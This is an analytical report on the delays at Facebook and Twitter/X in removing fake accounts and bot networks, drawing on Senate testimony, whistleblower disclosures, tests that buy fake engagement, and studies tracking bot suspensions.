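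Twitter's defenders could reply that terrorist accounts are easier to recognize, because a recruiter has to make his message plain, while the agency's staff posed as ordinary Americans. By early 2018 the companies also shared a database of more than 40,000 digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. Twitter had warned in September 2017 that coordination among human-run accounts was much harder to spot than automation, and that acting against it was more likely to silence genuine users.

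But Twitter was suspending most terrorist accounts before they had tweeted, when there was no message to recognize. Edgett wrote that the tools looked for signs beyond the content of tweets. The agency's accounts gave off such signs too. John Kelly, whose company Graphika analyzed Twitter's data for the committee, found that the same computer had registered and run accounts posing as right-wing and left-wing Americans. Just over half of the agency's tweets in the ten weeks were automated. Twitter probably lacked a large set of known agency accounts to learn from, and it found thousands once other companies and investigators gave it leads. The difficulty of recognizing the accounts therefore explains some of the gap, but not why nobody followed up the ones Twitter had found in 2015.

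### A small share of a very large number

Facebook's figures covered a much longer period than Twitter's. In *Social Media Influences in the 2016 US Elections*, Stretch reported about 120 Pages with more than 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017. Facebook estimated that 29 million people had received these posts directly in their feeds, and that up to 126 million may have received something from the Pages once shares, likes and follows were included. The agency also spent about $100,000 on more than 3,000 advertisements, which about 11.4 million people saw.

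Stretch compared these numbers with the total traffic on Facebook, of which the agency's posts made up about one item in 23,000. Edgett made the same kind of argument for Twitter in his opening remarks to the *US Senate Committee on the Judiciary, Subcommittee on Crime and Terrorism*. He called the number of Russian-linked accounts "comparatively small", at about one hundredth of a percent of all accounts, and said their automated tweets made up a third of one percent of the election tweets that people saw.

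Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was not persuaded, and told the companies that the Russians were still active and that nobody, including the government, was doing enough to stop them. He called Facebook's advertisements the tip of a very large iceberg and asked the company to look at Instagram, where the agency had posted 120,000 items that the 126 million figure did not cover. The committee later judged Instagram the agency's most effective tool, with 187 million interactions compared with about 76 million on Facebook. Warner also thought Twitter was "vastly under-estimating" its fake accounts, and cited outside estimates that up to 15% of accounts, or 48 million, were fake or automated.

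Edgett stood by the company's estimate of under 5%. He said that outside researchers could not see phone numbers or login histories, and that their data included accounts Twitter's filters had already dealt with. Some of the disagreement came from counting different things. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrutiny Over Fake Accounts Turns From Facebook to Twitter* (2017) cites an estimate by Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California that 400,000 bots sent political messages during the 2016 election. That is eight times Twitter's final count, which included only bots with a Russian link.

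Twitter's later answers weaken its defense. The agency's 175,993 tweets drew about 352 million views in their first week, or roughly 2,000 each. The 2.12 million election tweets from the automated accounts drew about 455 million, or a little over 200 each. The agency's tweets therefore drew about nine times as many views each, but Edgett's opening remarks gave a share of views only for the automated accounts. A small share of traffic also doesn't show how long a company took to act.

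Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked whether Twitter had a reason to keep bots because they raised its user figures. Edgett replied that bots annoyed users and advertisers, and that spam accounts did not count toward the reported totals, though that is true only of the accounts Twitter has caught. The agency's accounts amounted to about 0.001% of Twitter's 330 million monthly users, so removing them could not have noticeably reduced that total. Fear of losing users is therefore a poor explanation for the delay in this case, though it may have mattered in larger purges such as the one in 2018.

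### What the companies left vague

At the hearings, executives made commitments that outsiders could check. Stretch promised more than 1,000 additional advertising reviewers. Edgett disclosed that Twitter had been leaving suspicious accounts visible, but unable to tweet, for 35 days while it waited for their owners to verify them, and said that it was cutting this to two weeks. The 35-day wait, which Twitter set itself, is one of the few delays whose length a company has stated.

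The lawyers were vaguer about the dates that matter most for measuring delay. Stretch did not say when Facebook began investigating the advertisements, when it first recognized the agency's accounts or on which day it removed them. He said that "many" of the advertisements had been paid for in Russian currency and called this a weak signal, but the committee concluded from Facebook's own data that almost all of them had been. Edgett said that before the election Twitter had judged the misuse it saw to be isolated incidents, but he did not say who made that judgment or whether anyone disagreed. He answered at least five questions from four senators with the same paragraph about improved detection, which cited 523,000 blocked logins a day.

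The companies also chose which data the Senate saw. The Senate Intelligence Committee relied on them to identify the agency's accounts and did not check their attributions itself, and it wrote that the data almost certainly did not cover all of the agency's activity. It gave the data to two teams of researchers, who produced New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* and a study by Oxford University's Computational Propaganda Project with Graphika. The Los Angeles Times' *New report on Russian disinformation, prepared for the Senate* (2018) noted that the data for the Oxford study stopped in mid-2017. Twitter published its full archive of agency tweets in October 2018. Facebook gave the committee about 61,500 posts from 81 Pages, although Stretch had testified to more than 80,000 posts from about 120.

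## What former employees disclosed about delay at Facebook and Twitter

The company lawyers who testified in 2017 did not say which employees had raised early warnings about fake accounts, or what happened to those warnings. Within days, Leslie Miley, a former Twitter manager, described one such warning to the press. Sophie Zhang gave her first interviews and testimony about Facebook in 2021, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, went public in 2022. Insiders are the best source on decision lag because they can sometimes say when a company first knew of a problem.

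### Leslie Miley and Twitter's growth team

Miley joined Twitter in 2013, started its product safety and security team in 2014 and moved in 2015 to the team that ran user logins. BNN Bloomberg reports that researchers from the University of California at Berkeley, who had found a large number of fake accounts, approached Twitter in 2015 for more data. Miley and two colleagues refused, but the meeting made them curious, and they analyzed Twitter's accounts themselves. Miley says that a significant percentage of all the accounts ever created had Russian or Ukrainian internet addresses, and that most of these appeared to be inactive or fake.

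Miley took the finding to his boss, who told him, "stay in your lane". The boss sent him to the growth team, whose job was to increase users and revenue. According to Miley, anything that would slow signups or remove accounts had to go through that team. He advised the team to delete most of the Russian and Ukrainian accounts, but it did nothing.

Ten other former employees, who asked not to be named, told Bloomberg that security had long come second to growth and free speech. Some said Twitter had turned down simple measures, such as requiring a phone number at signup or labeling automated accounts. The growth team often resisted such proposals because it cared most about monthly active users, the number Wall Street used to value the company. But the former employees also said Twitter was short of engineers and had gone through more than half a dozen product chiefs in several years, which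 would have slowed enforcement even without pressure to protect the user count.

Twitter replied that it had fought spam from Russia and Ukraine for many years and took action against millions of such accounts every week. It did not say whether the growth team had rejected Miley's advice. The reply supports part of his story, because Twitter was then challenging only a few million suspicious accounts a week worldwide. If "millions" of them came from those two countries, Twitter must have known the region was a major source of fake accounts.

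Miley has no records of the tallies, so nobody can check how many accounts he found or how many were fake. Nobody has shown that these accounts later spread propaganda, either. The Intercept's *How Twitter Secretly Benefits From Bots and Fake Accounts* (2017) states that they became active during the 2016 election. Bloomberg's report supports only a weaker claim, that many of the bots that favored Donald Trump had been dormant for a long time. If the accounts Miley found included those bots, Twitter's decision lag was more than two years, since its large search for Russian-linked accounts came in late 2017.

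The Intercept compared Twitter with Wells Fargo, the American bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, which made its growth look better to investors. On this reading, Twitter kept fake accounts because deleting them would have reduced its user count and share price. But Miley says most of the accounts were inactive or fake, and deleting the inactive ones would not have lowered Twitter's count of monthly active users, which excludes accounts unused for a month. The growth team had a stronger commercial reason to resist phone checks at signup, because the checks put off some real people as well as bots. Twitter announced its email-or-phone check for new users in June 2018, about three years after Miley's warning.

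### Sophie Zhang and the president's fake supporters

From January 2018, Zhang's job at Facebook was to prevent fake engagement, most of which was ordinary spam. In her spare time she found a network of more than a thousand fake Pages that promoted Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras, with hundreds of thousands of fake likes. *Facebook looks the other way when it comes to Azerbaijan and others*, by AIW, a website that monitors internet freedom in Azerbaijan, summarizes *The Guardian*'s reporting on her disclosures.

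A Page is a Facebook profile for a business, an organization or a public figure. The operators made their Pages look like personal accounts so that readers would take each like as one citizen's support. TIME describes this as a loophole because Facebook had rules to keep personal accounts authentic but no such policy for Pages.

Zhang told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook took nine months to open an investigation and eleven and a half months in all to take the network down. TIME reported the wait for an investigation as eleven and a half months, but the committee transcript clearly gives nine. Nearly four-fifths of the delay passed before anyone was assigned to the case, and the investigation and removal took the remaining time, about two and a half months. The network returned immediately afterwards.

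Facebook delayed acting on the network even though an employee had already found it and taken it as high as Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of integrity. Zhang said everyone agreed that the situation was terrible but not on what to do or how much priority it deserved. Rosen told Zhang that the company's investigators would prioritize campaigns in the United States and western Europe and foreign adversaries such as Russia and Iran. He added that Facebook did not have "unlimited resources".

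Facebook took longer to respond in Azerbaijan: 426 days, or about 14 months. Zhang found thousands of Pages, again made to look like people, that flooded the Pages of independent news outlets and opposition politicians with comments. The comments arrived almost exclusively on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour's break for lunch. Zhang told the committee that the network belonged to the government and that government employees ran it.

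One reason was that nobody at Facebook was responsible for Azerbaijan. The eastern Europe and Middle East policy teams each left it to the other, and no operations staff spoke Azerbaijani. In response to Zhang's disclosures, Ali Karimli, an opposition leader, thanked Facebook for giving the opposition a voice and suggested that it hire an Azerbaijani speaker.

The harassment continued after Facebook responded. On March 4, 2021, the Azerbaijani outlet Azad Soz posted about two men sentenced to eight months, and the post drew more than 1,500 comments. *The Guardian* examined the top 300 and found that 294 came from fake Pages. AIW had also reported about 500 fake Pages targeting Meydan TV, a Berlin-based news outlet, and all of them were still active almost a month later.

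*The Guardian* saw internal documents on more than 30 cases of political manipulation in 25 countries, all of which Facebook's own staff had detected. Facebook responded to a case in Poland in one day, and it also acted quickly in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. It acted slowly or not at all on cases in Mexico, Iraq, Afghanistan and much of Latin America, and it had not investigated those in Tunisia, Mongolia, Bolivia and Albania.

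Rosen's priorities explain only some of this pattern, because Taiwan, South Korea and Poland are outside the United States and western Europe. The cases Facebook handled quickly may have involved foreign adversaries or drawn questions from outsiders. Zhang said nobody outside Facebook was pressing it about the networks she found, and governments do not report their own employees. She mainly argued to colleagues that the networks were so obvious that someone would notice them, and that it would look awful if the press learned Facebook had known for a year. The press did find out, because she publicized the cases herself.

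Zhang doubted that engagement or user numbers played any part in Honduras. She guessed that Facebook was reluctant mainly because a takedown would take time, and perhaps also for political reasons, since the beneficiary was a head of state. Facebook hesitated more over accounts tied to politicians, which rewarded politicians for cheating openly. Zhang compared this to police who arrest an ordinary bank robber at once but hesitate for a year when the robber is an unmasked member of Parliament.

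Zhang's evidence does not fully show how much of the delay came from staff shortages and how much from political caution. Both were present in Honduras and Azerbaijan, where the networks served the government and the countries mattered little to Facebook's business. Comparing networks with and without ties to politicians in the same country would help, but Zhang gave no counts or dates for the difference she saw between them.

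Zhang said that nobody directly refused her requests until the end of 2019 or the start of 2020, when she was told to drop her political work "on pain of being fired". She guessed that people had avoided giving an official answer because it would look bad on the record. Facebook fired her in August 2020 for poor performance, which she attributes to putting this work ahead of what her managers wanted.

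### Peiter Zatko and the number Twitter reported

Zatko, a well-known security expert who goes by Mudge, joined Twitter in November 2020, and the company fired him in January 2022. In July 2022 he filed a disclosure with US regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what listed companies tell investors. News organizations published it on August 23. By then Elon Musk was trying to back out of his agreement to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, claiming the company had more bots than it admitted. Zatko's main complaints concerned security and privacy, but he also alleged that Twitter's executives had reasons not to count bots.

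Zatko's argument depends on how Twitter counted its users. In 2019 it stopped reporting monthly users and adopted monetizable daily active users (mDAU), the daily users to whom it could show advertisements. Popli (2022), in *What the Twitter Whistleblower Disclosure Means for Elon Musk*, explains that Twitter never published the formula. The count excluded accounts that Twitter believed to be automated and accounts it could not earn money from, such as those in regions where it sold no advertisements. Zatko alleged that Twitter preferred mDAU because it could define the number itself. The monthly total had swung when Twitter removed bots, according to passages of his disclosure in NTD's *Whistleblower Says Twitter Lied to Musk About Spam Bots*.

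Twitter also told investors that fewer than 5% of its mDAU were false or spam accounts, and described how it arrived at this estimate in a letter to the SEC (Twitter, 2022). Each quarter, staff reviewed thousands of accounts drawn at random from its mDAU. Several trained reviewers separately checked each account against the rules on spam and manipulation, using public information and private data such as registration and contact details. Twitter then averaged the monthly results.

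The 5% figure therefore measured the bots that remained in Twitter's count, not all the bots on the platform. Suppose that a platform has 100 active accounts and 23 are bots. If its software recognizes and excludes 20 of them, 80 accounts remain in the count. Reviewers who sample those 80 will find that three, or about 4%, are bots. The company can truthfully report a figure below 5%, although 23% of its active accounts are bots. Musk's team estimated that 33% of "visible accounts" were false or spam. Nobody independently verified that estimate, but even if it was correct, it would not have contradicted Twitter's figure.

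Zatko alleged that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million tied to mDAU growth, and a bot that Twitter failed to recognize counted toward that growth. But executives also had a reason to keep bots out of mDAU, according to Zatko's lawyers, quoted in Vice. Bots do not buy anything, so advertisers would find their campaigns less effective if many were counted. Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, had tweeted in May 2022 that Twitter was "strongly incentivized to detect and remove as much spam as we possibly can". According to TRT World, Zatko accused him of lying.

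Neither incentive applies to bots that Twitter had already excluded from mDAU, because removing or counting them would not have changed that figure. Zatko's lawyers wrote that millions of active accounts fell outside mDAU, some because they were spam bots, and that executives had "little or no personal incentive" to measure how common bots were. A company that reports mDAU can delete a bot it has recognized without lowering the figure, but it also has less reason to do so quickly.

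Zatko says that in early 2021 he asked the head of site integrity, whose staff dealt with manipulation, how many spam bots there were, and was told "We don't really know." He blamed outdated tools and understaffed teams, and said a source at the company had told him that senior managers feared accurate figures would hurt Twitter's image and valuation. According to Fortune (2022), he told CNN that executives "had no appetite to properly measure the prevalence of bots". However, four people familiar with the process told *The Washington Post* that Twitter kept several internal tallies of spam beyond the published figure. Twitter was therefore measuring some spam, though perhaps not the total Zatko wanted.

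Twitter's Read-Only Phone Only tool locked suspected bots into read-only mode until someone entered a code sent to a phone. Research that Zatko ordered found that it blocked more than 10 to 12 million bots a month, with fewer than 1% false positives. He says a senior executive proposed switching it off after a handful of locked-out users complained in direct messages, and that executives had proposed this several times before. If the 1% is a share of the blocked accounts, the tool could have locked out as many as 100,000 real people a month, so the complaints may have had merit. Popli does not report that Twitter ever switched it off.

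### What the disclosure proved

Twitter said it had fired Zatko for "poor performance and ineffective leadership" and that his account was full of inconsistencies and inaccuracies. Agrawal called it a "false narrative" in a memo to staff.

Lawyers who followed the Musk case thought Zatko's disclosure proved little about the 5% figure. Ann Lipton, a law professor at Tulane University, told Popli that Zatko was basically alleging that mDAU was the wrong metric, not that Twitter had misreported it. Adam Badawi of the University of California, Berkeley, saw nothing in the document that contradicted Twitter's earlier statements. The columnist Matt Levine, cited in Columbia Journalism Review, also doubted that the disclosure would help Musk. After Zatko testified in the Senate in September, Hetzner (2022) reached a similar judgment about the hearing in *Whistleblower Zatko trashed Twitter in Congress*.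 Musk completed the purchase that October, before a trial could test the claims.

On June 15, 2022, before the disclosure became public, SEC staff wrote to Twitter to ask how it calculated the same 5% and what judgments went into it. They also asked about an error that had inflated mDAU for three years. In March 2019 Twitter had launched a feature that let people link several accounts and switch between them. When someone used the main account, Twitter counted all the linked accounts as active. Its data scientists noticed the mistake only in March 2022, while looking into possible new features.

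The staff asked who had found the error and how Twitter could still say its internal controls worked. Twitter answered that the overcount was immaterial because it was under 1% in every quarter from late 2020 to the end of 2021. It could not recalculate the earlier quarters because it no longer had the data. Nelson (2022), in *Twitter 'bot' staff comment letter dialogue published on EDGAR*, reports that the staff had finished their inquiry by the end of July.

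This exchange neither confirms nor refutes Zatko's allegations, because Twitter could explain its method, as the staff asked, without drawing a fresh sample of accounts. The error did not involve bots, since real people owned many of the linked accounts. But a mistake in Twitter's most prominent user figure went unnoticed for three years, which makes Zatko's claim of careless measurement more believable.

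Zatko's evidence on what prompted Twitter to act is stronger, because some of it came from outside consultants. While at Twitter he hired the Alethea Group to examine how the company handled disinformation and manipulation. Hendrix (2022), in *Transcript*, records senators quoting the group's report at the September hearing. The consultants found Twitter "consistently behind the curve", and employees told them the company usually acted only after reporters, partner organizations or political officials flagged something. Zatko testified that other executives had made the consultants sign a separate contract and told them not to give him the results.

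In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the senators, Zatko (2022) described Twitter's work against disinformation as "minimal, superficial, and sporadic". Most of it covered English, and during American elections it depended on people reading posts by hand. Twitter could not extend this to countries whose languages those people did not speak. This matches Zhang's account of Facebook in Azerbaijan.

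### Does money explain the delays?

Miley and Zatko both describe executives who put growth ahead of removing bots. But fear of a lower user count cannot explain the delay in Honduras, where a tiny network lasted almost a year after Zhang reported it. That fear also did not prevent Twitter's 2018 purge, although pressure from Congress and the press may have outweighed it.

Miley and Zatko give better evidence that Twitter was reluctant to inconvenience real users. Phone checks deter some genuine signups and produce complaints, and both men describe managers who opposed such checks. That reluctance would delay action against all kinds of bots, including those that added nothing to the user count.

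Money also affects which cases get staff. Zhang said Facebook paid more attention to the United States, Britain and India because they mattered more to the company, and that nobody heard of its advertising marketing team being short of resources. Zatko told the Senate that Twitter put projects that increased revenue or users ahead of long-term repairs. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him to say that Twitter had left employees' access to user data unfixed because of money, Zatko answered that it was about "whatever crisis and the other priorities" and agreed only that a repair would most likely have cost money. Employees often think their own teams need more people, so these complaints would be weaker evidence without the dates from Poland and Azerbaijan.

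Commercial pressure can also speed a company up. Zatko wrote that one-time fines had not changed Twitter's priorities, but threats to its future revenue had, such as losing access to a market or the right to earn money from certain data. He was writing about privacy and security, and bots might be different, but regulators who wanted bots removed faster could apply the same kind of pressure.

Miley and Zhang both describe a problem with who had the power to decide. At Twitter, removals needed the approval of a team that Miley says cared more about growth numbers than about fake accounts. At Facebook, the people who interpreted the rules also had to keep politicians friendly. Zhang supported a proposal to separate those jobs in large companies, much as newspapers separate their editors from their business departments. Separation would remove one reason for delay, but not others, such as Facebook's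 lack of Azerbaijani speakers.

### How far to trust an insider

The three accounts differ in how much they reveal about decision lag.

| Case | First signal inside the company | Company's response | Decision lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Russian and Ukrainian accounts | Miley's analysis, 2015 | None from the growth team, according to Miley | Unknown, possibly more than two years |
| Facebook, Honduras | Zhang's report | Takedown, but the network returned at once | 11.5 months |
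| Facebook, Azerbaijan | Zhang's report | Action, but fake Pages were still active in 2021 | 426 days |
| Facebook, Poland | Detection by staff | Quick action | 1 day |
| Facebook, Tunisia, Mongolia, Bolivia and Albania | Detection by staff | No investigation | Never closed |
| Twitter, bots in general | No single date | Phone checks, which executives proposed ending | Not measurable |

Zhang's cases are the most useful because they have dates and journalists saw documents about them. The documents also covered cases that Facebook handled quickly, which matters because people rarely blow the whistle on a network that their employer removed the next day, so insiders' stories usually make a company look slower than it is. Zhang did not say how long the networks had been running before she found them, so even her figures leave out the detection lag.

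Each insider also saw only part of the company. Zhang worked on political cases alone and outside her assigned job, so she may not have known about competing emergencies that kept investigators busy. Zatko learned some of what he alleged from colleagues, and the head of site integrity did not report to him. Miley could describe what he told the growth team but could only infer why it did nothing.

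All three had fallen out with their employers. Twitter laid Miley off at the end of 2015, after he had said he planned to leave out of frustration with management and the company's lack of diversity. He turned down a severance package so that he could speak freely. Facebook and Twitter each said they had fired one of the other two for poor performance. These grievances are a reason to check the accounts against documents, but they do not make the accounts false, and Zhang's grievance may have grown out of her warnings.

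### Zhang's proposal to test the platforms

Zhang wanted a way to measure enforcement that did not depend on employees risking their jobs. The British bill before the committee relied partly on regular self-assessment reports from companies. She warned that this would reward companies for looking less hard for violations, because those that found fewer would have fewer to report.

She proposed that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, test each platform by having experts post prohibited content, such as terrorist material, under controlled conditions and compare the share that each company removed. The experts could also report harmless posts to find out how often a company wrongly took them down, since a platform could otherwise score well by deleting too much. Researchers already run a similar test on a small scale by buying fake engagement and timing its removal.

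The testers would know when they planted each item and have a complete list of them, and company reports lack both. But a planted post mainly tests a platform's filters and the staff who read reports. The delay in Honduras came after an employee had found the network, when managers had to decide whether a president's fake supporters were worth investigating. To test that decision, a regulator would have to imitate a politician's network and hide the test from the company for months.

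## How long fake accounts survive in outside tests and tracking studies

Since 2019 the Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Riga that NATO accredits but does not command, has run a test much like the one Zhang proposed. Its researchers buy fake likes, comments and followers for posts they created for the test, so they can count what a platform misses as well as what it removes. Other researchers identify bots by their behavior and check months or years later which ones are gone. These tracking studies follow far more accounts for longer, but nearly all of them cover Twitter, now X.

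### Six rounds of buying fake engagement

*Falling Behind* (Bay and Fredheim, 2019) describes the first round. In May and June 2019, the team spent €300 on engagement from 16 sellers, 11 of them Russian, for 105 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Most of the posts were on fake profiles that the team had created. A few were on real, verified accounts, but the team chose bland posts at least six months old, such as New Year's greetings, so that nobody would notice the sudden popularity and alert the platform. For four weeks, the team tracked how much of the engagement was still visible. In July, it reported a random sample of the 18,739 accounts that had delivered the engagement, and it tracked that sample until the end of August.

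Four in five of the purchased items were still online after four weeks, and more than 95% of the accounts the team reported were still active three weeks later. Platforms had promised extra vigilance during that year's European elections, so the team considered these results something of a best case for the companies.

Later rounds followed the same plan, again avoided politics, and gradually added TikTok, the Russian network VKontakte and Bluesky. The latest and largest round ran from September to November 2025. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe buying engagement for 126 posts from ten sellers, which exposed 30,011 fake accounts. They put the cost at €252, although their summary gives that figure for a side experiment with advertisements.

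| Round | Average share of accounts removed, earlier reports | The same average, according to the 2025 round's report | Reported accounts removed within five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25% | About 20% | 0% to 10%, depending on the platform |
| 2022 | 16% | About 14% | 0% to 3% |
| 2024 | 15% | About 13% | 0% to 6% |
| 2025 | Not applicable | 50.4% | 2% to almost 25% |

The first two columns of percentages should agree. The lower figures equal the sum of the six platforms' removal rates divided by seven, which treats Bluesky as having removed nothing in years when nobody tested it. The higher figures are therefore probably more accurate.

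On that basis the average rose from 15% in 2024 to 50.4% in 2025. Part of the rise comes from the team checking the accounts after five weeks in 2025 but after four in 2024. VKontakte's rate also rose from 2% to 96%, which could fit a wider tightening of digital control, though the team could not establish the cause. The average for the five platforms other than VKontakte and Bluesky still rose from about 18% to about 40%.

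| Platform, 2025 round | Identified accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still visible after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70.35% |
| X | 82% | 43.41% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56.20% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79.40% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84.03% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68.13% or 83.13% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two figures for the share of fake engagement left on TikTok, 83.13% in their text and 68.13% in their table. The higher figure fits their grouping of TikTok with Instagram among the weaker platforms, but they also count TikTok among the platforms that improved most, which fits the lower one. Both are lower than the 2024 figure of 99.85%.

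Removing a fake account does not always remove its engagement. Bluesky removed more than half of the fake accounts but left up all of their engagement, and VKontakte kept most of the likes and shares from accounts it had deleted. The posts therefore still looked more popular than they were.

The Facebook results are compatible with Meta's statement that it often catches fake accounts within minutes. When the team tried to create accounts automatically in 2025, Facebook suspended them immediately. But sellers trade in accounts that have already passed that check, and 61% of those the team identified on Facebook were still there five weeks after the purchase.

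Some platforms seem to protect advertisements better than ordinary posts. The team ordered fake comments on advertisements it had launched from purchased accounts. None appeared on TikTok and less than 1% appeared on Facebook, although TikTok removed only 4% of the accounts that boosted ordinary posts. Platforms have a commercial reason to be strict with advertisements, because advertisers want reactions from real customers. However, the sellers may have failed to deliver the comments, and Instagram, which also depends on advertising, showed more than three times the number ordered.

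Companies have told the team that they concentrate on content likely to have a large impact or cause harm, and the test purchases are deliberately small and harmless. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) acknowledge that their 2024 round, which cost €58, probably went unnoticed because of its size. But sellers use the same accounts for other customers. In 2019, up to four in five of the accounts that the team identified on Facebook had also engaged with political content, so by leaving them up, Facebook also left other customers' campaigns alone.

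### What happens after someone reports the accounts

In the last step of the test, researchers report accounts to the company on a known date and measure how long it takes to act. In the 2022 round, Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, reported 150 accounts to each platform. Within five days, Facebook had removed 3% of them, TikTok and VKontakte had each removed 1%, and Instagram, YouTube and Twitter had removed none.

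Fredheim and colleagues understood from conversations with the companies that platforms tend to wait until reports reach a threshold before acting. Some caution makes sense, because acting on every report would let people silence their rivals by reporting them. But a threshold works badly against bots that only add likes or followers, because these bots rarely annoy anyone in particular and may never collect enough reports.

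In 2025, X removed 82% of the identified accounts but only 2.5% of the ones the team reported. Timing explains part of the gap. The team sent its reports five weeks after the purchase, when X had already removed most of the accounts, so it could only report those that X's systems had missed. X also had only five days to act on the reports. Still, it left nearly all of the reported accounts up, even though the team had told it exactly which ones to look at. Facebook removed nearly a quarter of the accounts reported to it, although its own systems had caught far fewer.

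Over longer periods, platforms differ widely in how many fake accounts survive. In 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk rechecked the accounts the team had reported in 2022. On X, 11.3% were still active, compared with 54% to 67% on VKontakte, Facebook and Instagram and 82% to 95% on YouTube and TikTok. The low figure for X may not be due to the reports, because X could have found the accounts itself at any time in those two years.

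TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the 2025 results with the team. When the team showed it a sample of the manipulated posts, TikTok removed the fake engagement on them but did nothing about the same kind of activity on the other posts. In the rounds up to 2024, it had removed between 0% and 4% of the fake accounts flagged in ordinary reports. Its fuller response to a research center that was about to publish its findings suggests that it matters who complains. Zhang had described something similar at Facebook, where the threat of a newspaper story led the company to act.

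### Turkish bots that kept coming back

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* follows bots that push slogans into Turkey's list of trending topics. Hundreds of bots tweet a slogan within the same minute, adding random words from a dictionary, and delete the tweets before the slogan reaches the list. Twitter's trending algorithm did not check for deletions, so the slogan stayed on the list after the tweets were gone.

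This unusual behavior made the bots easy to recognize for anyone recording tweets as they appeared. The study used a 1% sample of all tweets, which included deletion notices, and also closely tracked about 5,000 bots. It identified 212,916 bots from attacks between 2015 and 2022. To check that the bots were centrally controlled, the research team gave a decoy account's password to a phishing website that the fake trends advertised. The account then took part in 563 attacks in six months.

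The study found that by February 2023 Twitter had suspended 22% of the 195,116 bots from the 1% sample. Another 19% no longer existed, perhaps because their operators had closed them. The remaining 59% were still on the platform.

Twitter removed the bots in waves. It stopped a large group in June 2018, the month of a Turkish general election, but 85% of those bots had begun their attacks before that month and so could have influenced the campaign. The operators had replacements working almost immediately. Twitter acted faster against some of these. Of the bots that stopped in February 2019, 62% had started in January or February, so Twitter stopped them in under two months. More than 10,000 bots stopped in October and November 2021. Fake trends fell from about 30% of Turkey's top five trends in 2021 to 10% by March 2022, then rose to 20% by November 2022.

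About 40% of the bots were gone whether the study had seen them in one attack or in more than 20, so Twitter seems to have caught bots in batches rather than by noticing how active each one was. The research team told Twitter about the attacks twice, but the attacks were still going on in April 2023. Twitter kept removing accounts but did not close the loophole that made replacing them worthwhile.

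### Disposable accounts on Japanese-language X

X removed a much larger share of the accounts that Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues studied in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026). They collected every post from May 2024 to March 2026 that X's software had classified as Japanese, and found that many came from accounts writing mostly in Chinese. They treated a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts were such texts. They found 734,173 coordinated accounts, which had posted about 495 million times, mostly empty phrases, good wishes and offers of easy money.

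X had suspended 96.79% of these accounts by the time Ichikawa and colleagues looked them up, compared with 22.0% of 57,200 accounts they drew at random from the other Chinese-language accounts in the collection. The median coordinated account posted for about 1.8 days, versus roughly ten months for ordinary Chinese-language users.

These numbers are impressive but cover only crude bots. Ichikawa and colleagues looked for repeated text, which X's spam filters probably look for too, so both would flag many of the same accounts. The sample leaves out bots that vary their wording, which makes X's record look better than it was. The study also required at least 13 posts per account, so it missed accounts that X removed sooner, which makes X's record look worse.

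Despite a suspension rate of almost 97%, the coordinated accounts' share of all posts in the collection rose from 5.56% in April 2025 to 22.75% by June. Operators who register accounts seconds apart can lose nearly all of them and still keep posting.

### Why exact suspension dates are rare

Neither study shows which day X acted against a given account. Most researchers look accounts up long afterwards. Even Pierri and colleagues, who checked within weeks, had to use the last sign of activity instead, because Twitter's data left out the date it acted.

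That substitute can be badly wrong. Of the Turkish bots still on Twitter, 87% had taken part in an attack at least a month after the last tweet visible on their profile. They deleted their attack tweets, so they looked inactive while they were still attacking. An account can also become inactive without being suspended. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) tracked bots that a black-market service used to sell retweets. In August 2017, 758 of them were active, but no more than 40 were active in any later month, although Twitter had not suspended them. Twitter may have restricted them quietly. For a second group, which Twitter did suspend, the study could not establish whether the bots went silent before the suspension or because of it.

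The accounts on Japanese-language X typically lasted 1.8 days, but it is unclear whether X or the operators ended their use. X may have suspended them after two days, which would be a very fast response. Or the operators may have abandoned them after two days, and X may have removed them months later. In that case, the delay might not matter, because the accounts had already served their purpose.

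Ramalho's *High-level Approaches to Detect Malicious Political Activity on Twitter* (2021) describes a system that followed about five million accounts in Portuguese-speaking Twitter and recorded new suspensions daily from mid-April to June 1, 2020. Daily checks can date each suspension to within about a day. Ramalho concluded that Twitter's pattern of suspensions did not suit the political trolls and spreaders of fake news in the data. Such monitoring has to begin before the suspensions happen, and it depends on data access that researchers have since largely lost.

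### Why suspension is not proof of a bot

Researchers often use suspension as a sign that an account was fake. *Information Operations in Turkey* assumed that the accounts Twitter had suspended from its sample belonged to the operation it was studying. But Twitter also lists hacked accounts and abusive tweets among its common reasons for suspension. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020) ran a bot detector on 9,639 suspended accounts from tweets about the Covid-19 pandemic and found that 73.4% looked strongly like bots. The rest may have been people who broke other rules, though the detector also makes mistakes.

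The same problem applies to the 22.0% of accounts suspended in Ichikawa and colleagues' comparison sample, some of which may be subtler bots and others real people. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so Ichikawa and colleagues treat the 96.79% as support for their method rather than a measure of its accuracy. Survival is equally weak evidence that an account is genuine, since roughly 115,000 Turkish bots were still on Twitter in 2023.

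### Does public suspicion come before removal?

Users sometimes notice bots before a platform acts. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) tested whether users' suspicion of an account predicts its removal, using the logs of Botometer, a free Indiana University service that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be automated. Excluding automated bulk requests, the logs contain about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023.

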